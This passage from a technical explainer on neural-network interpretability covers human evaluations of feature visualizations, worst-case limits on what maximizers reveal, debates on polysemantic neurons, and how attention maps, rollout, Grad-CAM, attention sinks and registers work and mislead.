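I would put less weight on the exact ranking, because a heatmap is itself only an estimate of where a feature is.

With HSIC heatmaps, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from about 6 points to 1.4, and ViT-S drops below both CLIP and DINOv3. SigLIP and DINOv2 are at the bottom either way. Participants saw the synthesized picture, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the scores do not show how much the synthesized picture contributed.

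### Models aligned with human perception

Some researchers hope that a model's features will be easier to understand if the model rates similarity between images as people do. They call this alignment with human perception, which is different from alignment with human values because a model can match people's judgments about which birds look alike and still treat photographs of people unfairly.

In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) used the clicking task to compare DINOv2, DINOv3 and an aligned version of DINOv2, trained further on people's judgments of similarity within sets of three images. They analyzed responses from 119 participants. The median score was 71.2% for DINOv2, 78.1% for DINOv3 and 86.8% for the aligned model. The aligned model's lead over each of the others was statistically significant, but the difference between DINOv2 and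 DINOv3 was not.

The additional training lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 84% to 77% and made the features more local and visually less rich. A small, well-defined spot is easier to click on, so part of the improvement may come from features that are easier to find without being easier to understand.

A later study by Colin, Oliver and Serre, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, distinguishes fine-grained similarity, such as how alike two species of butterfly look, from coarse-grained similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Across the six models in the table, the click score rose with coarse-grained alignment (a correlation of 0.84) but not with fine-grained alignment (−0.41, not significant). Yet the aligned DINOv2 was trained on fine-grained judgments.

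Both results can be right, because the six models differed little in fine-grained alignment, from 83.5% to 87.8%, whereas the additional training raised DINOv2's alignment from 86.8% to 95.5%. Comparing a model with a retrained copy of itself is also better evidence of causation than a correlation across six models that differ in many ways. But only one model was retrained, and nobody has yet shown that the same training helps with others.

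### Naming a feature and predicting it

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether people who can name a sparse autoencoder's feature can also predict its activations. The study used two features of a model applied to bird photographs, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw five photographs, each divided into 16 patches with the feature's activation marked as low, medium or high, and wrote down what they thought the feature was. They then predicted the activation of every patch in ten more photographs. Of 21 participants, 16 gave usable answers.

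Most participants correctly named the two features, branches and water. They were less good at predicting activations. Their predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 would be perfect. Gemma, a language model, reached 0.66 and 0.88 on the same features, even though it received written descriptions of the image patches instead of the images. Someone who knows that a feature responds to water evidently still doesn't know much of what affects its activation, such as whether ripples count for more than a smooth surface. The study tested only two features, both with obvious names, so it can't show how well people would do on a typical one.

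Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether a language model, Gemma, could replace human participants, because testing thousands of features on people is expensive. Gemma's scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62 across 14 photographs, but with so few photographs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

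## Why a feature visualization can misdescribe a unit

In the two-input wolf classifier, both inputs range from 0 to 1. Its score, s = x1 + 3·x2 − 2, is highest at (1, 1), a very wolf-like animal in deep snow, where it equals 2. It is lowest at (0, 0), where it equals −2. Now take a second classifier that gives the larger weight to the animal instead of the snow:

t = 3·x1 + x2 − 2

Its score also has a maximum of 2 at (1, 1) and a minimum of −2 at (0, 0). But for the husky in the snow, with x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.9, the score is 3 × 0.2 + 0.9 − 2 = −0.5, so it classifies the dog as a husky. The original classifier gives a score of 0.9 and labels the dog a wolf. Someone who knew only the extremes could not tell which of the two classifiers they had, or whether it would classify this dog correctly.

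Activation maximization did recover the 1-to-3 ratio of the weights earlier, because that search kept every input at length 1. Under the same constraint, the second classifier would have had a different maximizer, (0.949, 0.316). The maximizer points in the direction of the weights only because the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and units beyond a network's first layer compute something more complicated than that.

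### What the extremes leave open

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) prove that the problem is general. They give the user the exact maximizer and minimizer of a unit f and its activations at both, f_max and f_min, which is more than any real feature visualization provides. Every input value and activation lies between 0 and 1. The user may apply any rule to predict f(x) for a new input x, and the researchers judge the rule by its largest error over all inputs.

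One possible rule is to guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, every time. Since the activation always lies between the two extremes,

|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

and the guess is never off by more than half the range. This rule ignores the pictures completely. Yet no rule can guarantee anything better. For any unit and any rule, there is another unit with exactly the same extremes for which the rule's error is at least half the range.

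Two units can have identical feature visualizations and still respond differently to most images. In a hypothetical case, both units have an activation of 1 at the same maximizer and 0 at the same minimizer. The first unit's activation is 0 almost everywhere and rises to 1 only in a tiny neighborhood of the maximizer, while the second's is 1 almost everywhere and drops to 0 only close to the minimizer. For a photograph far from both points, the activation is 0 in the first unit and 1 in the second. Because the visualizations are the same, a reader can't predict the activation from them. A guess of 0.5 is off by 0.5 for both units, and any other guess is off by more for one of them.

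Geirhos and colleagues also prove a similar result for the easier question of whether f(x) lies closer to the maximum or the minimum. In the wolf example the midpoint is 0, the decision boundary, so this amounts to asking whether the answer is "wolf" or "husky".

The researchers considered whether increasingly strong assumptions about the unit would help the user. It does not help to know that f is part of a neural network, that the network learned from examples, that f never falls when an input rises, or that its graph is bowl-shaped (convex). Even a user who knows that f is a weighted sum of two or more inputs can misjudge it, as the two wolf classifiers show.

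There are few exceptions. One is a constant function. Another is a weighted input plus a constant when there is only one input, because two points determine a straight line. The last is a unit with a small, known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the activation can change with the input. If the activation can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, an input at distance 3 from a maximizer with activation 1 must have an activation of at least 0.7. This last exception covers only the easier question, and it probably doesn't apply to many ordinary classifiers, since tiny adversarial changes can switch their answers.

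### From worst cases to trained networks

These results concern guarantees, so they compare a unit with every other function of its kind that has the same extremes, including some that may hardly ever occur in practice. Geirhos and colleagues included networks trained to fit examples, so training does not rule out the bad cases, but the proof does not show how common those cases are.

The theorem does not contradict the experiments in the previous section, which found that people who see feature visualizations predict activations better than chance. Participants presumably assume that a unit whose maximizer looks furry will also respond to fur in photographs, and often it does. But the maximizer alone cannot support that assumption. The assumption also seems to hold mainly near the top of the unit's activation range, because participants' accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance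 on photographs just below the most activating ones.

How much the worst case matters depends on what the visualization is for. A rule of thumb that usually works is enough for someone browsing a network for ideas, but an auditor can't use it to rule out a rare, harmful response, because such a response may leave both extremes of the unit's activation unchanged.

Showing several visualizations instead of one is more helpful when the unit is simpler. A weighted sum of two inputs has only three unknown numbers (two weights and a constant), so one additional input is enough to distinguish the two classifiers in the wolf case. At (0, 1), snow with nothing wolf-like in it, the original classifier scores 1 and the other scores −1. For a function without such restrictions, no finite number of known points determines the rest, and two units can give the same outputs on a hundred images and different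 outputs on nearly all others. The varied pictures in *Feature Visualization* also come only from the high end of the unit's range, so they add little about the middle. The input that distinguished the wolf classifiers was an ordinary test case, extreme for neither of them, for which the two candidate descriptions imply different scores.

Regularizers move the published picture away from the true maximizer, which is the only point the theorem covers, so the theorem no longer applies to the picture. But they also bring the picture closer to photographs, which are the inputs people usually care about.

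### Whether visualizations and photographs activate the same units

The grass around the lawn mower in Nguyen and colleagues' synthetic picture is evidence that the network uses grass to recognize lawn mowers, but only if the network processes the synthetic picture much as it processes a photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet, also called Inception-V1. They used last-layer units, each of which stands for one class, so it is clear what each should detect. They synthesized a picture for each class with the method of *Feature Visualization*, fed it back into the network and recorded the activations in every layer. Then they did the same with photographs.

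To compare two images in a given layer, they used Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the layer's activations from lowest to highest for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. Because a raw correlation is hard to interpret, they rescaled it:

similarity = (r − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r is the correlation between photographs of a class and the visualization of that class, r_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_different is the correlation between photographs of different classes. Suppose two cat photographs correlate at 0.50 in some layer, a cat and an airplane at 0.30, and a cat photograph and the cat visualization at 0.32. The similarity is then 0.02/0.20 = 0.1, so the visualization is barely more cat-like than an airplane is. (These numbers are invented.)

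The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where photographs of a class resembled its visualization about as little as they resembled photographs of unrelated classes. It rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

The mismatch extended into layers that *Feature Visualization* had described as responding to parts of objects, where the network should process a good picture of a cat much as it processes a photo of one. Some mismatch in the early layers alone would be harmless, because a picture can have odd colors and textures and still show a cat. The rise near the end is also less reassuring than it seems, because the search was designed to raise the score for the class. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

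That conclusion is a little stronger than the experiment supports. A rank correlation counts every activation in the layer, including hundreds that may have nothing to do with cats. A visualization could strongly activate the few units that matter for "cat" and still score near 0 because everything else in it is strange. The test also covers only one network from 2014, one method from 2017 and the units of the last layer. VITAL would probably do better, though partly because it optimizes something close to what the test measures. Still, the result is a reason not to assume without evidence that a network processes these pictures like photographs. Anyone who wants to infer from the synthetic lawn mower that the network uses grass should also cover the grass in real photographs and see whether the lawn mower score falls.

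Geirhos and colleagues also showed that people can build networks whose visualizations are unrelated to their normal behavior, which makes feature visualization a poor basis for auditing a model that someone else supplied.

They advise using feature visualization to explore and other methods to confirm. They also recommend always looking at natural examples, though they note that people can manipulate those too. They want anyone who proposes a new visualization method to run the similarity test on it. Failing the test is a reason to distrust the method, but passing doesn't prove that it is reliable. This advice is close to what the method's inventors expected. Erhan and colleagues had hoped that a maximizer could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing", and *Feature Visualization* warned that the method would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself.

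### Units with more than one role

Polysemantic units make the maximizer problem concrete. Imagine a unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, with activation

a = the larger of 10·cat and 8·car

where "cat" and "car" measure from 0 to 1 how clearly each appears. The maximizer is a perfect cat face, with an activation of 10. A car contributes nothing to it, although a photograph of a car on its own still produces an activation of 8. Natural examples can have the same blind spot. If the collection contains enough clear photographs of cats, the nine strongest will all be cats.

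If the unit instead adds its two responses, a = 10·cat + 8·car, the picture that activates it most contains both a cat and a car, possibly merged into something that is neither. The viewer can see that the picture is odd but may not be able to say why. Synthesizing several different pictures can help in either case, but only if the search happens to find the second role, and nobody knows in advance how many roles the unit has.

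*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such neurons as a roadblock for the researchers who first tried to reverse-engineer GoogLeNet. The leading explanation for them was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is one possible cause of it. If a network represents "cat" as equal activation of two neurons, and "car" as activation of one neuron with negative activation of the other, both neurons respond to both things. This is polysemanticity without superposition, because the network has as many neurons as features.

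By 2023 the standard view was that single neurons are the wrong thing to study. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and gave the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

### Evidence that neurons are cleaner than they looked

Several studies from 2026 challenge this view, mostly with language models. Each transformer layer contains attention heads followed by a block of ordinary neurons called an MLP. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues tested how many of these neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for one simple task, continuing "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is" (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the logits for "are" and "is". Keeping about 200 of the top neurons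 and setting all others to their average activation preserved the model's preference almost perfectly, while setting those 200 to their averages instead removed it almost completely. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they examined the output of the MLP block, where every number is a weighted mixture of all the neurons' activations. Using the activations themselves reduced the number of components needed by a factor of about 100. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status the mixtures lack. But their result concerns how few neurons a task needs, and a neuron that is essential for producing "are" after "parents" can still do several other things in other sentences.

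Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous. In his October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he calls it a V-shape neuron. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a Doberman's face or a snail's shell. A later revision of the essay, mentioned in HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. The V-shape description is better evidence than a resemblance in a picture because it correctly separates foxes from snails, which "cats and cars" does not.

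Cammarata also estimates how common such neurons are. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. For comparison, a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

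The size of that jump is misleading because, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *I Can See Everything*, the two figures are not comparable. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. The model is the same, but the tools and the standard for "one meaning" have changed. Cammarata says the 90% depends on how weak activations are counted and what qualifies as one thing, and advises against taking it as a precise score.

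What counts as one feature matters a good deal for feature visualization. Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that start responding to related inputs as they learn. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this account, the neuron has one function that has spread to related inputs. But someone who had seen only its response to "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself", so a single example can mislead even about a neuron that Cammarata would call clean.

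Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which measured neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They report that most neurons have either one role or one that far outweighs the others, and that some are genuinely polysemantic. AI agents described the neurons in words, and a second model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. But random text is usually easy to distinguish from such passages, even with an incomplete description. One neuron in the study responds mostly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes, and a description that left out the tornadoes would probably pass this test nearly every time.

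Two of their other findings are more relevant to the argument about maximizers. Given the descriptions, a model could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This is a way to synthesize feature visualizations for language, which the usual method cannot do. They also found that a neuron's strongest activations account for most of its influence on the rest of the network. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the blocks they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If that holds generally, knowing how a neuron behaves near its extremes is more useful than the theorem of Geirhos and colleagues suggests, because its unknown behavior in the middle of the range matters less.

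It may not hold to the same degree elsewhere. The LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models and measured the share of neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues needed. Individual neurons may be easier to describe in larger models, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold over the same range.

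*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines how neurons affect the model's output instead of which inputs activate them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it raises the score of "John" as the next word, since the software is called John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of when it activates did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure does not measure how often a neuron contributes different concepts on different occasions.

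The John neuron also shows a limit of feature visualization that a better search would not fix. Even with a perfect set of maximizers, showing password tools and Gospels, a viewer would not know what the neuron is for, because feature visualization only finds the inputs that activate it.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is not persuaded that much has changed. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also worries that a complete picture of what a neuron does will be hard to guarantee, even if parts of its behavior make sense. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron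 for socks.

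## How attention maps are computed and what distorts them

A transformer computes attention weights every time it processes an input, so anyone with access to the model's internals can save the weights and draw them as a map. This requires no search, unlike feature visualization, where different searches can produce different images. A single head's map records its attention weights exactly, but it leaves out the rest of what the head computes, and a model has many heads.

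### Inside one attention head

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or image patches) and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. Each attention head multiplies a token's vector by three learned tables of weights to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. Roughly, the query represents the information relevant to a token, the key represents the information a token contains, and the value is what the head copies if the query and key match.

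To compare a query with a key, the head takes their dot product, meaning that it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides this score by a constant, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. For all positions at once, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Q, K and V are tables with one row for each token, containing the queries, keys and values. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. The number d is the number of entries in each query or key. The softmax normalizes each row separately, so the weights in a row sum to 1. The grid of weights, usually written A, is the attention map. Its entry in row i and column j is the weight given to token j's value when computing the output for token i.

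The division by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of queries and keys were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key would have variance d. When scores are large, the softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token and its gradients become tiny, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would hinder training. In models that generate text, the head also sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of 0.

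Finally, the head multiplies its average by an output matrix, and the layer adds the result to the vector the token already had. This addition, called a residual connection, preserves the token's own information even if no head attends to that token.

If a head has d = 4 and the keys of three tokens have dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the current query, dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as it did for the dog, cat and crab logits near the beginning. (Without the division, the first token's weight would be 0.87.) An attention map would show the first token brightly and the third barely at all.

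Now suppose that the three values, at full weight, would raise the answer's logit by 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. The contributions are the products of weights and values:

| Token | Score | Weight | Effect of value at full weight | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Second | 1 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Third | 0 | 0.09 | 3.0 | 0.27 |

The third token receives the least attention and supplies about 70% of the total.

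Something similar happens in real models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position i as a sum over the tokens j:

y_i = Σ_j α_ij · f(x_j)

where α_ij is the attention weight and f(x_j) is the token's vector after the value and output tables. They suggest measuring the length of each term α_ij · f(x_j) instead of α_ij alone. They tried this on BERT with 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. BERT puts a separator token after each paragraph, and many heads give it very large weights, but its terms turned out to be short. Across heads and positions, the separator's weight and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely canceled out. This agrees with an earlier finding that changing the attention to separators hardly affects BERT's guesses for missing words.

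BERT also reduces the influence of common words through the length of their transformed vectors, which an attention map cannot show. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while a word's attention weight had almost no relation to its frequency (0.06).

The length of a term is still an incomplete measure, because it does not capture direction. A long vector can raise the answer's logit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The next section covers the long dispute over how well the attention weights themselves indicate importance.

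### From many heads to one map

Each of BERT's 144 heads produces its own attention map for the same sentence. Most people want a single map, so they have to combine them.

The easiest way to combine attention heads into one map is to average them. If one head puts 0.9 of its weight on the snow and 0.1 on the dog, and another does the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each, which describes neither head. Averaging over layers blurs the signal and ignores the layers' different roles, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*.

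Depth is a difficulty even for a single layer's map. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "cabinets" contains information from the whole sentence, so attention to that position is no longer attention to the word "cabinets". Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed a correction, attention rollout, in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They average the heads in each layer and then trace how information could have traveled from the input tokens up to a given position. To account for residual connections, they assume that half of each new vector comes from the old one. The adjusted map for a layer is

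Â = (A + I)/2

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that every position attends fully to itself. The rollout is the product of the adjusted maps:

Rollout = Â_L · … · Â_2 · Â_1

for a network with L layers. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, this amounts to multiplying the weights along each path from an input token to the final position, and then adding up the paths.

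A two-layer example shows the effect. The image consists of a snow patch and a sky patch, and the network makes its prediction from an additional classification token. In the first layer, the sky position puts 0.9 of its attention on the snow and 0.1 on itself, while the classification token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the classification token puts 0.8 of its attention on the sky position, 0.2 on itself and none on the snow. The second layer's map therefore gives the snow a weight of 0. In the rollout, the snow gets a weight of 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 through the sky position, and the sky itself gets 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22.

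Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". To estimate each word's importance, they replaced it with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table shows the average rank correlation between these importance scores and three kinds of map, over 2,000 sentences. The third kind, attention flow, treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each input token.

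| Map | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention did well in the first layer, where each position still represents its own word, but badly in later layers. But the improvement from rollout may not carry over to larger models and other tasks. Abnar and Zuidema compared the maps with gradients instead on a pretrained model that judges whether a film review is positive. In the last layer, the correlations were close to zero for raw attention (0.09), rollout (0.13) and flow (0.14).

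Abnar and Zuidema also warn against applying rollout directly to models that generate text, because it is biased toward early tokens. Consider three tokens in a model whose heads always divide their attention evenly among the current and earlier positions. After two layers, the rollout for the third token gives the first token 0.32 and the second 0.24, even though every head weights the two equally. After twelve layers, the first token has 0.94. This bias comes entirely from the order of the tokens, and they recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

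Rollout uses only attention weights, so it ignores the values and the MLP blocks between attention layers. It does not distinguish tokens that raise an answer's score from tokens that lower it. The map also doesn't depend on which answer is being explained, so a photograph of a husky in the snow gets the same map for "wolf" as for "husky". Chefer and colleagues also say that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens.

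Gradient-weighted methods use the answer's logit to deal with the last two problems. *DEX-AR* (2026) gives a simple version. It starts with R = I and updates R at each layer:

R ← R + (Σ over heads of A ⊙ ∂y/∂A)⁺ · R

Here y is the logit, ∂y/∂A is its gradient with respect to the attention weights, ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with 0. In the example with three tokens, the gradients are 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. Multiplying them by the weights gives 0.07, 0.05 and 0.27, which equal the contributions, so the third token would now be the brightest.

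In a deeper network the result is only approximate, since a gradient describes small changes. The method also discards negative evidence. If the third token's value lowered the logit by 3.0 instead of raising it, that token would disappear from the map despite having the largest effect of the three. A "wolf" map of the husky photograph would omit anything that counts against "wolf", such as a floppy ear. One can draw a second map for "husky", but then has to compare the two by eye.

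The full method of Chefer and colleagues replaces A in this product with a relevance score traced backward from the answer through every layer of the network, including the MLP blocks and residual connections. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the method did better on both images and text than maps based on attention alone. However, it needs separate rules for each kind of component, so adapting it to a new network design takes work.

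### Class activation maps with the same name

In papers about images, "attention map" sometimes means something unrelated to attention heads. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the term when comparing heatmaps for convolutional networks, which need not contain attention heads.

Their method, Grad-CAM, generalizes class activation mapping (CAM), which only worked for networks with a particular arrangement of final layers. It starts with the channels of the last convolutional layer. For each channel k, with activations F_k, the method computes an importance w_k for a class by averaging a gradient over all positions:

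w_k = average over positions (i, j) of ∂y/∂F_k(i, j)

Heatmap = (Σ_k w_k · F_k)⁺

where y is the logit of the class. Suppose one channel responds to snow and another to floppy ears, with importances of 0.5 and −0.4 for "wolf". At the bottom of the photograph, the snow channel has an activation of 4 and the ear channel 0, so the sum is 2.0. At the dog's head, the snow channel has 0 and the ear channel 3, so the sum is −1.2, which the method replaces with 0. The heatmap for "wolf" therefore shows only the snow.

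Grad-CAM is a form of gradient attribution (Sarpong and Commey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). An attention map shows the proportions in which a head mixed information, whereas a Grad-CAM heatmap estimates which regions raised the score of a chosen class. Grad-CAM heatmaps distinguish between classes. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the heatmap for each animal covers that animal, whereas the saliency maps for husky and flute looked the same.

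The heatmaps are coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells for networks such as VGG, so they can show that a cat mattered to the prediction but not that its stripes did. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore also multiply the heatmap by a finer map based on pixel gradients. Averaging the gradient over positions also loses information, because each channel then has the same weight everywhere in the image.

One test in the Grad-CAM paper drew a box around the brightest region of each heatmap and checked whether it matched the labeled object. With VGG-16, Grad-CAM failed on 56.5% of photographs and a map of pixel gradients failed on 61.1%, counting wrong classifications as failures. But the test measures whether a heatmap finds the object, not whether it faithfully shows what the model relied on. If a classifier recognizes wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful heatmap would highlight the snow and fail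 the test.

### Attention sinks

Most attention maps of a large language model are likely to show a bright column at the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. In Llama-2-7B, heads in every layer after the first two put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it was.

Their explanation begins with the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1 even at positions where the head has nothing useful to copy. If two words both have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 0.5, and the head adds the average of their values to the current position. But if there is also a first token with a score of 6 and a value close to zero, that token gets 99.5% of the weight and the words get about 0.25% each. The head then adds almost nothing, even though its map shows intense attention to the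 first token.

The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it. Xiao and colleagues tested whether its meaning also matters by having Llama-2-13B process a book while keeping only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 5,158. When they kept the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but their meaning hardly mattered.

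Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) examined many more models in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. By this standard, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink on ordinary text, and 91% did on random strings of tokens. When the input was a single repeated token, the figure was 0%, because the attention was spread across the identical tokens. Sinks also appeared in a model with only 14 million weights.

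The sink's value vector was unusually short, as Kobayashi and colleagues had found for BERT's separators. But its key pointed in a direction that matched nearly every query, so it got high scores regardless of the text. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters and replaced the softmax with a function that lets all the attention weights be small at once, no sinks emerged. This is the best evidence that the sum-to-1 rule is a cause of sinks, though Gu and colleagues say only that sinks stem from it "at least partially".

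*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives very high attention but carries little information. The second condition is necessary because an important word can also receive a lot of attention. Sinks are special tokens such as the separator in BERT, the first token and some punctuation in text generators, and background patches in vision transformers.

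Cropping the sink out of a map can make the map more misleading. In the example above, removing the first token and rescaling the rest gives each word a weight of 0.5. The cropped map suggests that the head took information from both words, when it took almost none. Rollout doesn't solve the problem either, because it treats attention to a sink as information from that token and carries the error through every layer.

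### Background patches and registers

The bright spots in a vision transformer's attention map often lie on empty sky or a blank wall. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues investigated these spots in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), mainly using DINOv2, a model that learns from unlabeled images. They found that about 2% of its patches had output vectors with a norm, or length, roughly ten times that of the other patches. These high-norm patches looked much like their neighbors, so the network could overwrite them and lose little information about the image. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

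To learn what these patches contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors of single patches. The classifiers predicted a patch's position in the image correctly 42% of the time for ordinary patches and 23% of the time for high-norm patches. But high-norm patches were more informative about the whole image. A classifier identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79% of the time from one high-norm patch, compared with 17% from one ordinary patch. The network had apparently discarded what was in the high-norm patches and used the space to store information about the entire image.

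This distortion differs from the one involving the first token in language models, whose value contributes little. A head that attends to a high-norm patch of sky may well be using information stored there, but that information is about the aircraft. The map correctly shows which position the head read from, but it misleads about which part of the photograph the information came from.

Darcet and colleagues gave the network other places for storage by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no part of the image and are dropped at the end. Models trained with registers had no high-norm patches, and the spots in their attention maps disappeared. One register was enough to remove the spots, though they used four. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, while that of the two other models they tried changed by at most 0.1 points. A method that finds objects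 from a model's internal maps improved from 35% to 55% on one collection of photographs with DINOv2, but got slightly worse with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

In March 2026, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the work on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* They confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 model, but size was a poor predictor of which models had high-norm patches. Small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT3 had them too, and one small OpenCLIP model was affected at least as much as a larger one. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, had none, and neither did the two smaller DINOv2 models.

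A patch can receive excessive attention without having a long vector, as happened in the second-largest DINOv2, although the earlier paper had treated the two as one. Checking vector lengths is therefore not enough to show that an attention map is clean. The information stored in patches with long vectors also differs between designs. In PVT, a transformer that reduces the image's resolution in stages, these patches were worse than ordinary ones for recognizing the image but perfect for determining position.

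It is not known whether registers would help all the affected models, because Baxevanakis and colleagues could test them only on DINOv2, the one family with published versions both with and without registers. In DINOv2, registers cleaned up the maps and raised accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Models without stray patches, such as DINO, seem not to need registers, but the others still need to be tested.

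### Changing the map without changing the answer

Vision-language models answer questions about images by feeding image patches into a language model along with the text. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) asked ten of these models about small details in large photographs. They knew where each detail was, and they counted an image patch as a sink if it lay outside the area containing the detail and received at least 100 times its even share of attention. In seven of the models, sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of all attention to the image.

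The sinks came mostly from the language model. Two of the systems used the same image encoder with different language models, and sinks held 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other. Zhang and colleagues found that the key of a sink patch pointed in the same direction as the key of the text sink, the text token that absorbs the most attention. When they gave eight random patches the text sink's key, those patches attracted 91% to 97% of the attention to the image, compared with at most 9% for random keys of the same length.

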